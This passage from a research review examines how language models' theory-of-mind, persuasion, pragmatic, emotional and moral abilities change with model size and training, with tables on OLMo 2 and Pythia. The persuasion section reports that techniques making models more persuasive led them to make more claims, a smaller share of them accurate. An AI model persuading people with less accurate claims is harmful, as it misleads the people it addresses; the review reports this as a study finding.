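The human effect fell in the middle of the models' range, but this is weak evidence of a match because the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible human effect. Some models showed the opposite effect, while in the most extreme one the odds differed by a factor of more than 100,000. An estimate that large usually means that the model nearly always chose one place after "thinks" and the other after an action. The effect also tended to be stronger in larger models, so a sample with more of them would probably have put people at a lower percentile.

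The researchers propose an explanation from linguistics. Saying that somebody "knows" something takes for granted that it is true, while saying that they "think" or "believe" it does not. Rouillard and Schwarz (2018), in *Presuppositional implicatures*, describe how listeners draw conclusions from this choice. A speaker who says "John believes that I have a sister" seems not to have one, because a speaker with a sister would normally have said "knows". Linguists call this inference an anti-presupposition, and Trott and colleagues take the idea from work by Emmanuel Chemla.

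Rouillard and Schwarz add that the inference depends on the speaker being a reliable source. "John believes that Mary has a sister" suggests little about Mary's family, since the speaker may not know the facts either. But the narrator of a false-belief story knows where everything is. If the book is in the basket and Sean saw Anna put it there, the narrator would more naturally write that Sean "knows" it is there than that he "thinks" so. A reader who expects the narrator to choose words carefully therefore has a reason to complete "Sean thinks the book is in the" with "box".

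If writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, a language model that predicts their words could learn to expect a mistaken belief after "thinks" without reasoning about the narrator. This would raise scores on false-belief passages and lower them on true-belief ones. *Traces of Social Competence* reports this pattern.

That study also tried to change the effect by altering the internal states of the post-trained OLMo 2 7B. The researchers measured the average difference between the model's states on passages with "thinks" and on matching passages with an action. The model became more accurate when they added this difference to its states on false-belief passages that ended with an action, and also when they subtracted it on true-belief passages with "thinks". Both results fit the explanation, but the two endings differ by more than the verb, so the measured difference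 may include other features of the sentence.

The same problem affects the comparison of people and models. A person can only get a book *from* the place where it is, so "goes to get the book from the" may lead readers towards the real location. The effect could then come partly from the action sentence, even if "thinks" had no influence. The human evidence also comes from the 2022 experiment, which was not designed to test this idea.

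According to *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change over others' false belief*, children in Türkiye do better on a misleading-container task when the question uses *sanmak*, which means to think something falsely, than when it uses the more neutral *düşünmek*. This supports only the general point that a verb by itself can hint at the answer, because English "thinks" is much less explicit than *sanmak*.

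OLMo 2 13B can follow the hint even when the story contradicts it. *Developmental Trajectories* changed the last sentence to be about the character who had moved the object. Marta has just put the wine in the fridge, but after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage. The study did not test people on these altered passages, so it is unclear whether they would make the same mistake.

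New passages that change only the verb could separate the explanations. If "thinks" suggests a mistake, "Sean thinks the book is in the" should produce more answers naming the starting place than "Sean knows the book is in the", even when the story doesn't reveal whether Sean saw the move. Replacing "goes to get the book from the" with "looks for the book in the" would show how much of the original effect came from the action sentence.

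## False-belief results over the course of training

The 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested had all finished training, so we can't tell from their scores when a model starts to respond to a character's beliefs, or how quickly. Two teams have since run the same passages on checkpoints saved during training. One team's paper, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, compares 17 finished models and then follows four sizes of OLMo 2 through pretraining. The other team compared OLMo 2 with Pythia. In both teams' results, accuracy can rise on one half of the passages while it falls on the other.

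### Larger models improve on only half of the test

The 17 finished models range from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. In the *Traces of Social Competence* regression, each additional billion parameters adds 0.05 to the log odds of a right answer (95% interval 0.04 to 0.07). For a model that is right half the time, ten billion more parameters would raise accuracy to about 62%. But the improvement came from false-belief passages, and larger models did worse on true-belief passages.

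The wording of the last sentence also matters a great deal. The researchers describe sentences that mention only an action ("goes to get the book from the") as harder in general than sentences with "thinks", with a coefficient of −1.11. But in a regression with interactions, such a coefficient normally describes only the baseline condition, which here seems to be false belief. Adding the interaction of 2.07 between wording and belief state gives +0.96 for true-belief passages, so action sentences make those easier. This reading fits the results for OLMo 2, whose final accuracy across its four sizes averaged 64% after an action and 59% after "thinks".

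The coefficient for size needs the same caution, since it may describe only false-belief passages that end in "thinks".

### OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining

OLMo 2's training data are public, so the team could check them for the test passages. They searched about 437,000 post-training examples for exact matches and found none. For the pretraining web pages, they looked up the addresses where the passages are stored online. The web crawl behind the data had captured seven such pages, but none of the captures included the passages. Direct copying is therefore unlikely, but the data could still contain paraphrases, and they almost certainly contain other stories about people looking for things in the wrong place.

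The table gives accuracy at the last checkpoint of the main pretraining stage. Each percentage is based on 48 passages. The "difference" columns show, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose the starting place when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it. A model whose answers don't depend on the character's beliefs has a difference of zero, whichever place it chooses more often.

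| Model | Action, false belief | Action, true belief | Difference | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 77% | 2 | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 100% | 4 | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 90% | 44 | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 75% | 58 | 98% | 35% | 33 |

The 1B model mostly names the object's current location, regardless of what the character saw. The 7B model almost always does this after an action. This tendency produces both its 4% score on false-belief passages and its 100% score on true-belief passages, so neither score is much evidence of whether it tracks beliefs.

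From 7B to 13B, false-belief accuracy after "thinks" rises from 56% to 94%, but true-belief accuracy falls from 69% to 19%. The larger model has mainly acquired a strong bias towards the starting place, which it names 81% of the time even when the character watched the object move. Someone who tested only false-belief passages would mistake this bias for a dramatic gain in theory of mind. The gap between the two kinds of passage in how often the model names the starting place shrinks from 25 points to 13. That fall is within the margin of error, and percentages near 100 leave little room for a difference. In log odds, the gap is about 1.0 for the 7B model and 1.2 for the 13B model, so there is little sign that the larger model is more sensitive to beliefs after "thinks".

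On the passages that end with an action, however, false-belief accuracy rises by 50 points from 7B to 13B and true-belief accuracy falls by only 10, so the difference grows from 4 points to 44. The margin of error on this growth is about 17 points if the passages are independent, and about 24 if answers within a scenario correlate at 0.3. This is the best evidence in the table that larger OLMo 2 models respond more to what a character knows.

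The researchers compared the two wordings using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are if the wordings differ in accuracy than if they don't. In the three larger models, the factor was above 30 for five of the six comparisons and above 3 for the sixth. The 1B model showed no reliable difference.

They also plotted "strict" accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model is right with both wordings of the same passage. By this measure, small models do better on true beliefs and large ones on false beliefs. Strict accuracy has the usual drawbacks of all-or-nothing scores. The chance level falls from 50% to 25% if a model guesses independently on each wording. The score also hides which wording causes the errors. The 13B model gets 90% of true beliefs right after an action but only 19% after "thinks", so its strict score can't exceed 19%, which makes it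 look as if the model hardly ever recognises a true belief.

### Grammar comes much earlier

The same team tested when OLMo 2 learns grammar, using 100 sentence pairs for each of the 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP, a collection of pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. According to the main text, the model passed 80% accuracy on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens and beat chance on the false-belief test after 12.5%. The team describes the second period as about 25 times longer.

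The two percentages, 0.05% and 12.5% of training, differ by a factor of 250, so "25 times" is probably a slip for 250. The appendix gives looser figures that are consistent with these percentages. It puts grammar within 25 billion tokens and stable above-chance performance on the false-belief passages after at least 300 billion, a factor of 12 or more. The 7B model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, so 0.05% is about 2 billion tokens and 12.5% is about 490 billion, both within the appendix's limits.

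The grammar milestone also required 80% accuracy, while the false-belief milestone only required more than 50%, so using the same threshold for both would widen the gap. The 7B model finished at 57% on the full false-belief test. The appendix describes its behaviour on the passages as erratic, with false-belief accuracy falling during training.

Children's language ability is also related to their success on false-belief tasks, and some psychologists think that grammar helps children represent what other people believe. The order in which OLMo 2 learns the two abilities is compatible with this idea but isn't a test of it. Grammar helps to predict almost every sentence in the training text, so a model would probably learn it early whether or not it helped with beliefs. A better test would be to remove sentences of the form "she thinks that…" from the training text and check whether false-belief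 scores fall.

### Pythia never leaves chance

The study comparing OLMo 2 with Pythia covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and three of OLMo 2, from 1 to 13 billion. Pythia stayed at chance at every size. OLMo 2 1B did not improve, but the 7B and 13B models improved late in pretraining. In a regression, the interaction between model size and training tokens was positive (0.07), meaning that extra size helped more in models trained on more text.

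The ability therefore does not appear at a single model size. A 12-billion-parameter model fails after training on 300 billion tokens, while a 13-billion-parameter model from a different family, trained on different text, has some success after 5 trillion.

The researchers report each model's average accuracy over the checkpoints they tested. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures and measure the same difference as the previous table.

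| Model | False belief | True belief | Difference after an action | Difference after "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | 53% | 4 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 40% | 59% | −4 | 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 34% | 64% | −3 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 47% | 53% | −4 | 4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45% | 61% | −3 | 16 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 49% | 64% | 8 | 18 |

Pythia's results almost entirely reflect a bias toward naming the object's current place, which larger models do more often. As the models get bigger, true-belief accuracy rises from 53% to 64% and false-belief accuracy falls from 49% to 34%, but the differences stay close to zero. A test with only true-belief passages would wrongly suggest that Pythia improves with size, and one with only false-belief passages would wrongly suggest that it gets worse.

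The finished OLMo 2 models show the opposite trend, with the larger ones leaning towards the starting place. Because the effect of scale on this bias differs between families, researchers need to estimate the bias for each family separately.

Averaged over training, all six models did better on true beliefs than on false ones. The researchers call this pattern egocentric because the right answer for a true belief matches what the reader knows. These averages understate what a model could do by the end of training, since they include long stretches before it had learned anything relevant. By its last checkpoint, OLMo 2 13B did better on false beliefs than on true ones.

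### Following the story comes before following beliefs

A model might fail a false-belief passage because it has lost track of the object. To check this, the researchers asked OLMo 2 13B about the facts of each story. For a story in which David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, they asked where the wine was at the start and at the end, who first put it away, and who moved it.

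Accuracy on the two location questions generally rose before false-belief accuracy and ended up higher. The two questions have opposite answers, so a fixed preference for the garage or the fridge could not produce good scores on both. The model could therefore track where things were and complete a sentence with a location some time before it did well on beliefs. This makes it less likely that the later improvement on beliefs came from learning the format.

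The model did less well on questions about people. It correctly named Marta as the person who moved the wine, but throughout pretraining it also tended to name her as the person who had first put it in the garage. Its correct answers are therefore not evidence that it tracks who did what, since always answering "Marta" would produce them. The original questions used different verbs and only some named a character, so the researchers rewrote them to differ by a single word ("The person who put the book in the box was"), but the model still favored the same character.

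They see a contradiction here, since predicting where David will look should first require working out who handled the wine. That may be too strong, because a reader needs to know only that David saw the wine in the garage and missed the move, not who put it there. Still, a person who could answer the question about David's belief would rarely get the one about who handled the wine wrong, so the model may be reaching its answer in some other way.

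The results for Marta's own belief are more worrying. She moved the wine herself, but after "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B wrongly favoured the garage, as did only one other model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia. In the researchers' regression, "thinks" made the odds of the garage about nine times as high. The odds were also about 2.5 times as high in stories where David had missed the move, which should not affect what Marta believes.

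So part of what looks like sensitivity to David's belief may be a response to the story as a whole. If somebody misses a move, the model leans towards the starting place, whoever the question is about. The true-belief control can't catch this, because the story changes along with David's knowledge. A researcher could correct for it by also calculating belief sensitivity from questions about Marta:

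character-specific sensitivity = sensitivity for David − sensitivity for Marta

A model that tracks who knows what would have a high value for David and a value near zero for Marta, while a model that only detects that someone missed something would have similar values for both. The correction can reuse the same stories with a different name in the last sentence.

### What post-training adds

Post-training rewards a model for working out what its user wants, so some researchers have suggested that it might act like the social pressure on people to cooperate in conversation and improve theory of mind as a side effect. In the comparison of 17 models, versions trained to follow instructions did better than base models by 0.33 in log odds (interval 0.07 to 0.57). This advantage was larger by another 0.37 on false-belief passages that end with an action.

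Versions trained to reason had a larger coefficient of 0.74, but the interactions for action sentences on false-belief passages (−1.09) and for true belief (−0.93) offset it. If the coefficients add up in the usual way, reasoning training improved performance on false beliefs after "thinks" but slightly hurt it on false beliefs after an action (0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35) and on true beliefs after "thinks" (0.74 − 0.93 = −0.19).

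The team read each model's probabilities immediately after the passage, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. The coefficients therefore describe only how reasoning training changes a model's first guess. De Haan and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, which does reason before answering, solved every standard story they gave it. The intervals are also wide because only two of the model families included a reasoning version.

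OLMo 2's separate releases for different steps of post-training show that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation raised false-belief accuracy somewhat in the smaller models and had the least effect on the 32B model. True-belief accuracy mostly stayed the same, but it fell for the 1B model on passages that end with an action and fell clearly for the 32B model. The researchers suspect that the 32B model has learned the outline of a typical false-belief story so well that it ignores details that don't fit.

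The team that studied Pythia looked at the same steps in OLMo 2 and found the largest improvement on false-belief passages that end with an action. Improvement is most encouraging on these passages because their wording gives no hint that the character is wrong. Post-training did not change the effect of "thinks".

### Turning the effect of "thinks" up and down

The word "thinks" shifts models' answers towards the starting place, probably because of how writers use the verb. This shift causes much of the disagreement between the two halves of the test. The team that compared the 17 models tried to isolate it inside the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 7B.

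Their "think vector" is the average difference between the model's internal states after "thinks" and after an action. For each scenario, they calculated the vector from the other scenarios only, then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time. The effect was largest at layers 10 to 12.

| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Action, false belief | More accurate | Less accurate |
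| Action, true belief | Less accurate | More accurate |
| "Thinks", false belief | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| "Thinks", true belief | Little effect | More accurate |

If the vector only moves answers towards the starting place, adding it should help on false beliefs and hurt on true ones, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Six of the eight results fit this prediction. The other two come from adding the vector to sentences that already contain "thinks", where the researchers suggest that it is redundant and may disrupt the model. The vector therefore seems to control the bias, with no sign that it makes the model better at telling true and false beliefs apart.

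The team compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. Sahin and colleagues used a stricter control in their study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also added random directions of the same size and measured only the effect beyond what those produced. They derived their direction by contrasting outdated with up-to-date beliefs while keeping the wording of the question constant. Extracting both directions from one model would show whether "thinks" and a missed move act on the same internal signal.

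### Whether the late change is a jump

Whether OLMo 2 seems to have an emergent ability depends on which passages are plotted. From the smallest model to the largest, false-belief accuracy after an action is 25%, 4%, 54% and 83%, which looks like an ability appearing between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Over the same range, true-belief accuracy after "thinks" seems to collapse, with scores of 75%, 69%, 19% and 35% across the four models. Accuracy on all 192 passages rises fairly steadily, from 52% to 57%, 64% and 73%.

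The difference after an action (2, 4, 44 and 58 points) removes the bias and still rises steeply between 7B and 13B. But it is calculated from answers scored right or wrong, and the 7B model chose the starting place on only two of 96 passages. Because that model so strongly prefers the current place, a character's false belief could shift its probabilities a good deal without changing its answers, so it may be closer to the 13B model than these percentages indicate.

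The team that studied Pythia plotted the log odds for each condition across training, and they point to sudden shifts in OLMo 2's log odds towards the end of pretraining. Log odds have no pass mark, so the late change can't come only from a slowly moving score crossing 50%. It may be what Trott calls a phase transition, a sharp discontinuity in some measurable behaviour during training.

A sudden shift in log odds can still be a shift in bias. Setting the 13B model's average over pretraining, from the Pythia comparison, beside its final checkpoint in *Traces of Social Competence* suggests that both bias and sensitivity changed:

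| How often OLMo 2 13B chose the starting place | False belief | True belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an action, average over pretraining | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| After an action, final checkpoint | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| After "thinks", average over pretraining | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| After "thinks", final checkpoint | 94% | 81% | 13 |

After an action, the probabilities for the two kinds of passage moved in opposite directions, as expected if the model became more sensitive to beliefs. After "thinks", both moved towards the starting place. The two teams may have calculated probabilities slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large.

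It is harder to tell how abruptly sensitivity rose. The 50 checkpoints in *Traces* are about 100 billion tokens apart for the 13B model, so a rise between two neighbouring checkpoints could have taken that many tokens. *Traces* also tested every available checkpoint of the 7B model, and scores varied considerably from one to the next. Any single checkpoint, including the last, may therefore be unusually good or bad, and averaging the final few would be safer.

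The falling learning rate could also cause a late change, but two facts count against it. Over the last trillion tokens, the 13B model's rate fell only from about 19% to 10% of its peak. It then fell to zero during mid-training, and the team saw no clear change in strict accuracy. The training text also changed at that point, so the mid-training result is weak evidence.

False-belief accuracy after an action looks emergent in OLMo 2 by Wei and colleagues' definition, since nobody would have predicted 54% from 25% and 4%. To support the stronger claim that sensitivity to beliefs appears suddenly, researchers would need the difference in log odds at every late checkpoint, with a separate curve for each scenario, and more than one training run. PolyPythias includes repeated runs, but only for models far smaller than the Pythia models that already fail this test.

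Researchers could also look for the change inside the model. Sahin and colleagues found attention heads that respond to outdated beliefs, but only in finished, post-trained models. Trott describes a study of ambiguous words in which he and a colleague followed attention heads through Pythia's training. Certain heads began to attend to the adjective at about the time the model learned to tell a "marinated lamb" from a "friendly lamb". Disabling those heads made the model worse at the task, but had no effect at early checkpoints, before the model had learned it. The same experiment on OLMo 2 13B would show whether heads for outdated beliefs form gradually, long before the scores rise, or only when the log odds shift.

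## Results on persuasion, pragmatic language and other social tasks

To measure persuasion, researchers show people an argument that a model wrote, ask how much they agree with a policy, and compare their answers with those of people who saw no argument. The score is the difference in percentage points, so there is no pass mark that could make a small improvement look like a jump. False-belief stories, by contrast, have right answers, and the shape of the scaling curve can depend on how researchers mark them.

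### Persuasion by a single message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models in this way. According to its preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), 22 of them were open base models from five families, including Pythia and Llama 2, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The team post-trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples so that differences in post-training would not be mistaken for effects of size. The other two models were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

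Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. Of the 25,982 American adults who took part, about three quarters read one of these messages and a fifth read nothing. The rest read a message by a human writer.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points with each unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), which means

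1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size

The researchers call this "sharply diminishing returns" because going from 70 to 700 billion parameters gains no more than going from 7 to 70 billion. Most charts of emergence use a logarithmic axis, on which the same result is a straight line that another researcher might call steady improvement. Adding terms that would let the line curve did not improve the fit.

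To find out why larger models did better, the team measured each message's length, vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. None of these reliably predicted persuasiveness. A much cruder score did predict it. Each message got one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3. After adjusting for this score, the team found no significant effect of model size.

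So small models seem to fail largely because the task demands 200 coherent words, which they can't reliably write. An incoherent message persuades nobody, even if it is close to making sense, so a continuous score can still have a floor that hides early progress. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar weakness in another study, where a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasive its language was when told to.

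The team had not planned this analysis and warns that another factor could affect both model size and task completion. A more direct check would compare only the messages that earned all three points. If those are equally persuasive at every model size, larger models do better only because more of their messages meet that standard.

The task-completion explanation also fits poorly with a straight line. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had full marks for task completion, so if that is the full explanation, the curve should flatten near the top. The line predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters, the size the team assumed for these two, would beat a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points, but in the direct comparison Claude 3 Opus did not significantly beat Qwen1.5-7B. Either the curve levels off sooner than the line implies, or the estimates for single models are too noisy to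 tell.

The estimates for individual models are fairly noisy. The dropout figures imply that about 360 people read messages from the smallest Pythia model. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for that model is about 3 points, so the study could easily miss a jump of a point or two between neighbouring model sizes.

### Size against post-training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied persuasion through conversations instead of single messages. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing one of 707 political issues with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers gave many of the open models the same post-training and tested them alongside models that developers had post-trained in their own ways.

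| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in training computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The developers' own versions alone showed no reliable effect of scale. Their interval includes the 1.83 points found for the other group, though, so scale may matter just as much for them, with differences in post-training obscuring the effect.

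Models of the same scale can differ widely in how persuasive they are. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the researchers treat the two as equal in scale. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points, despite an estimated five times as much training computation. In a head-to-head test, the two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, a gain of that size would take about 160 times as much computation.

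The team also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply will change somebody's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9. The line for identically post-trained models predicts a similar gain from 40 times more computation. The methods that made models more persuasive generally led them to make more factual claims, and a smaller share of those claims was accurate.

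Persuasiveness seems to rise more slowly with scale in the conversation study than in the study of single messages, where a tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points. The studies differ in their participants, issues and measures of scale, but the range of model sizes may matter too. The smallest model in the conversation study had 500 million parameters, so the study left out the tiny models whose single messages had made little sense. It also relies on outside estimates of computation for the closed models, and its largest closed models date from early 2025.

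### Implied meaning

Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what people mean. Suppose a colleague asks whether you are going to the gym. You could say yes and explain that you have been slacking off, or reply "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke that assumes some familiarity.

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 650 such pairs of replies and asked 22 models to explain what the speaker intended and why somebody might prefer one reply to the other. The models were ten base models and twelve post-trained versions of six of them. GPT-4.1 marked each explanation out of ten against a reference that GPT-4o had written and three people had approved.

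Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10. Scores rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimisation, to about 8 or more. Larger models generally did better. GPT-4.1 compared explanations from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which share their pretraining text, and chose the larger model's 66% of the time.

Yu and colleagues argue that pretraining text matters as well as size, because Qwen3 1.7B scored 6.48 and OLMo 2 7B scored 6.13. Qwen3's developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2's developers used about 4 trillion. By the usual estimate, the smaller model received more than twice as much computation, so its higher score is unsurprising. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its quality.

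Higher scores after post-training may not reflect better understanding of the speaker, because a model that has learned to write tidy explanations will resemble the references more closely either way. The two ways of judging also disagree on OLMo 2 32B, whose average mark rose after supervised fine-tuning even though GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's explanations in 57% of direct comparisons. Human markers mostly agreed with GPT-4.1, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.85 on the marks out of ten.

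Yu and colleagues also repeated an older yes-or-no test of implied meaning on newer base models:

| Group | Base models | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Models from the original study | GPT-2-xl, OPT-13B, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 51.3%, 61.0%, 57.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 63.8%, 67.3%, 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 71.7%, 70.5%, 75.5% |

The original study concluded that models needed a certain kind of instruction training to do much better than guessing. Qwen3 0.6B now beats GPT-3 with about one three-hundredth of its parameters and no separate instruction training, so any threshold in model size is now far lower. Contamination could account for part of the gain, since the questions come from a dataset published in 2020. Scores rise gently within each model family, apart from a small dip at OLMo 2 13B. Because Yu and colleagues tested each model only at the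 end of a training stage, the results don't show when in pretraining the ability develops.

### Six tasks with human baselines

*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) introduced EPITOME, a set of six theory-of-mind tasks. One task tests the interpretation of remarks whose implied meaning depends on what the speaker knows. For example, "It's cold in here" is probably a request to turn on the heater, unless the speaker knows that the heater is broken. The false-belief task uses the same 192 passages that other researchers later gave to OLMo 2 and Pythia.

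In another task, David says that some of his three pizzas have cheese in the crust. If he has looked at all three, he probably means that not all of them do, but listeners should not draw that conclusion if he has looked at only two. Jones and colleagues ran two versions of this test, one with "some" and one with exact numbers.

They tested people and four base versions of GPT-3, usually thought to range from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for the base models from smallest to largest, then for text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions. Kosinski called this last model GPT-3-davinci-002.

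| Task | Four base models, by size | text-davinci-002 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 51, 46, 48, 61% | 74% | 83% |
| Nested mental states, up to seven levels | 63, 62, 63, 65% | 73% | 84% |
| Explaining remarks that aren't literally true | 19, 31, 48, 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | 58, 50, 47, 47% | 50% | 63% |
| "Some" and what the speaker knows | 17, 32, 43, 50% | 25% | 59% |
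| Exact numbers and what the speaker knows | 45, 42, 47, 49% | 45% | 73% |
| Explaining feelings in a Hemingway story | not reported | 62% | 46% |

Jones and colleagues report significant gains with size on the false-belief task, nested mental states, non-literal remarks and the test of "some", but the pattern of improvement differs between tasks. Explanations of sarcasm and white lies, which people marked with a rubric, improve at every step. False-belief accuracy stays near chance for three sizes and rises only at the largest. Scores on nested mental states rise by just two points over the whole range. A significant slope alone is therefore weak evidence of a curve's shape, and four sizes are too few to establish it.

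Indirect requests show no reliable trend, perhaps partly because the models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about the speaker, a format that tends to disadvantage small base models. Text-davinci-002 answered "yes" every time, which guarantees a score of 50%. Its log odds also didn't differ significantly between speakers who knew about the broken heater and speakers who didn't (p = 0.17), although a test with 16 pairs of stories could easily miss a small effect.

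On the test of how models interpret "some", text-davinci-002 scored half as high as the largest base model. Jones and colleagues devised the scoring for this test and warn that it may not measure the ability reliably. People also did poorly, perhaps because "some" could refer either to all three pizzas or only to the ones David had checked.

Jones and colleagues also note that in people, success on one theory-of-mind task often does not predict success on another. So there is little reason to expect performance on all six tasks to improve together in language models.

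Researchers have used SocialIQA, the multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, much more widely on open models. Jones and colleagues cite a score of 55% for GPT-3, against 84% for three human participants. Schaeffer and colleagues included the test in their comparison of Pythia, OLMo and three other open families, but their correlations for individual questions don't show whether social reasoning improves smoothly or suddenly as models grow. Plotting each model's average log odds and accuracy against its size would show this.

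### Emotion

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked at how models group emotions. They gave GPT-2 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) 5,000 short descriptions of situations, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is". They then read the probabilities of 135 emotion words. For each pair of emotions a and b, they multiplied the two probabilities in each situation and added up the results:

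C(a, b) = sum over situations of p(a) × p(b)

Optimism is probably a kind of joy if "joy" usually gets a high probability when "optimism" does, but "optimism" often gets a low probability when "joy" gets a high one. The researchers placed emotion a under emotion b if C(a, b) made up more than a set share of a's total across all emotions, and a smaller share of b's total than of a's.

GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree of emotions. Larger Llama models produced trees with more emotions and more levels, and the groupings resembled those psychologists have drawn up from people's judgments. The measure is continuous, but three Llama sizes are too few to locate a jump, and GPT-2 differs from Llama in much more than size. A larger tree may also partly reflect a larger vocabulary for emotions.

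The researchers report emotion recognition accuracy only for the 405-billion-parameter model, and the figure depends heavily on how answers are scored. The model chose the exact word out of 135 only 15.2% of the time, but it chose a word from the correct one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. A model that always named a kind of sadness, the largest group, would score about 27% on the easier measure. If smaller models were scored only on exact words, they could appear to recognise almost no emotions.

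*Whether, Not Which* (2026) separates noticing that a text is emotional from naming the emotion. Models with 1 billion parameters reliably noticed emotional text, but naming the emotion without obvious keywords required larger models. The mechanism also seems to change with size. Disabling the attention heads in a single layer of the 1-billion-parameter Llama removed 91.7% of the accuracy, while models with 8 or 9 billion parameters relied on many layers. The gap between these sizes is too wide to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual.

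### Moral judgment and social bias

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the most detailed study of morality during training, and it measures what a model's internal states contain rather than the judgments the model makes. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from those states, at each of 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training.

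Probes distinguished sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman" with an average accuracy that passed 70% within about 2 billion tokens and levelled off near 95%. Accuracy rose more gradually on sentences where the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. It reached 70% after about 10 billion tokens and levelled off at about 77%.

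To check that the probes were not just memorising words, Reblitz-Richardson trained them on three kinds of sentence and tested them on a fourth. Accuracy rose from 55% to about 82% over the first 19 billion tokens, while a classifier that only counted words reached about 60%. This rules out memorised words as the explanation, but the probes could still be relying on sentiment. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, and a probe could classify new sentences by their pleasantness without detecting anything moral. Testing the probes on sentences in which the pleasant word makes the act worse would check for this.

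Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise the probes could tolerate. Tolerance kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, mostly because the numbers inside the model had changed in size. Once Reblitz-Richardson corrected for that, tolerance hardly changed, so the original change was weak evidence of continued moral learning. A continuous measure can keep changing for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), a later paper in the same series, does not address whether models reach the right moral judgments.

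*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) tested the responses of 13 fully trained models to six classic moral dilemmas. Some models gave a justification that did not match the action they chose, and this inconsistency persisted across model sizes. The models also differed in design and training, so the result is only weak evidence that size has no effect. No published study seems to have tested a long series of checkpoints from one model on moral dilemmas.

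Evidence on social bias is also limited to particular models. When Okawa and colleagues asked Llama 405B to name emotions from the viewpoint of a physically disabled person, it wrongly answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all emotions. They did not report how this varies with model size. Biderman and colleagues reduced gender bias in Pythia by changing pronouns in the training text late in training. This shows that training text can alter this bias, but not how the bias develops without that change.

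### Cognitive development in Pythia

An early use of dense checkpoints in psychology concerned abilities that aren't social. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 154 checkpoints of each of eight Pythia models, 1,232 in all, on four abilities:

- Grammar, measured with BLiMP's sentence pairs.
- Number sense. People take longer to compare 8 and 9 than 2 and 9, so the researchers checked whether the model's internal representations of numbers are more alike when the numbers are closer. The score is the share of variation that a straight line explains.
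- Typicality. People consider a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin, and the score is the correlation between the model's ranking and theirs.
- Reasoning about patterns, using Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test, with the shapes turned into numbers.

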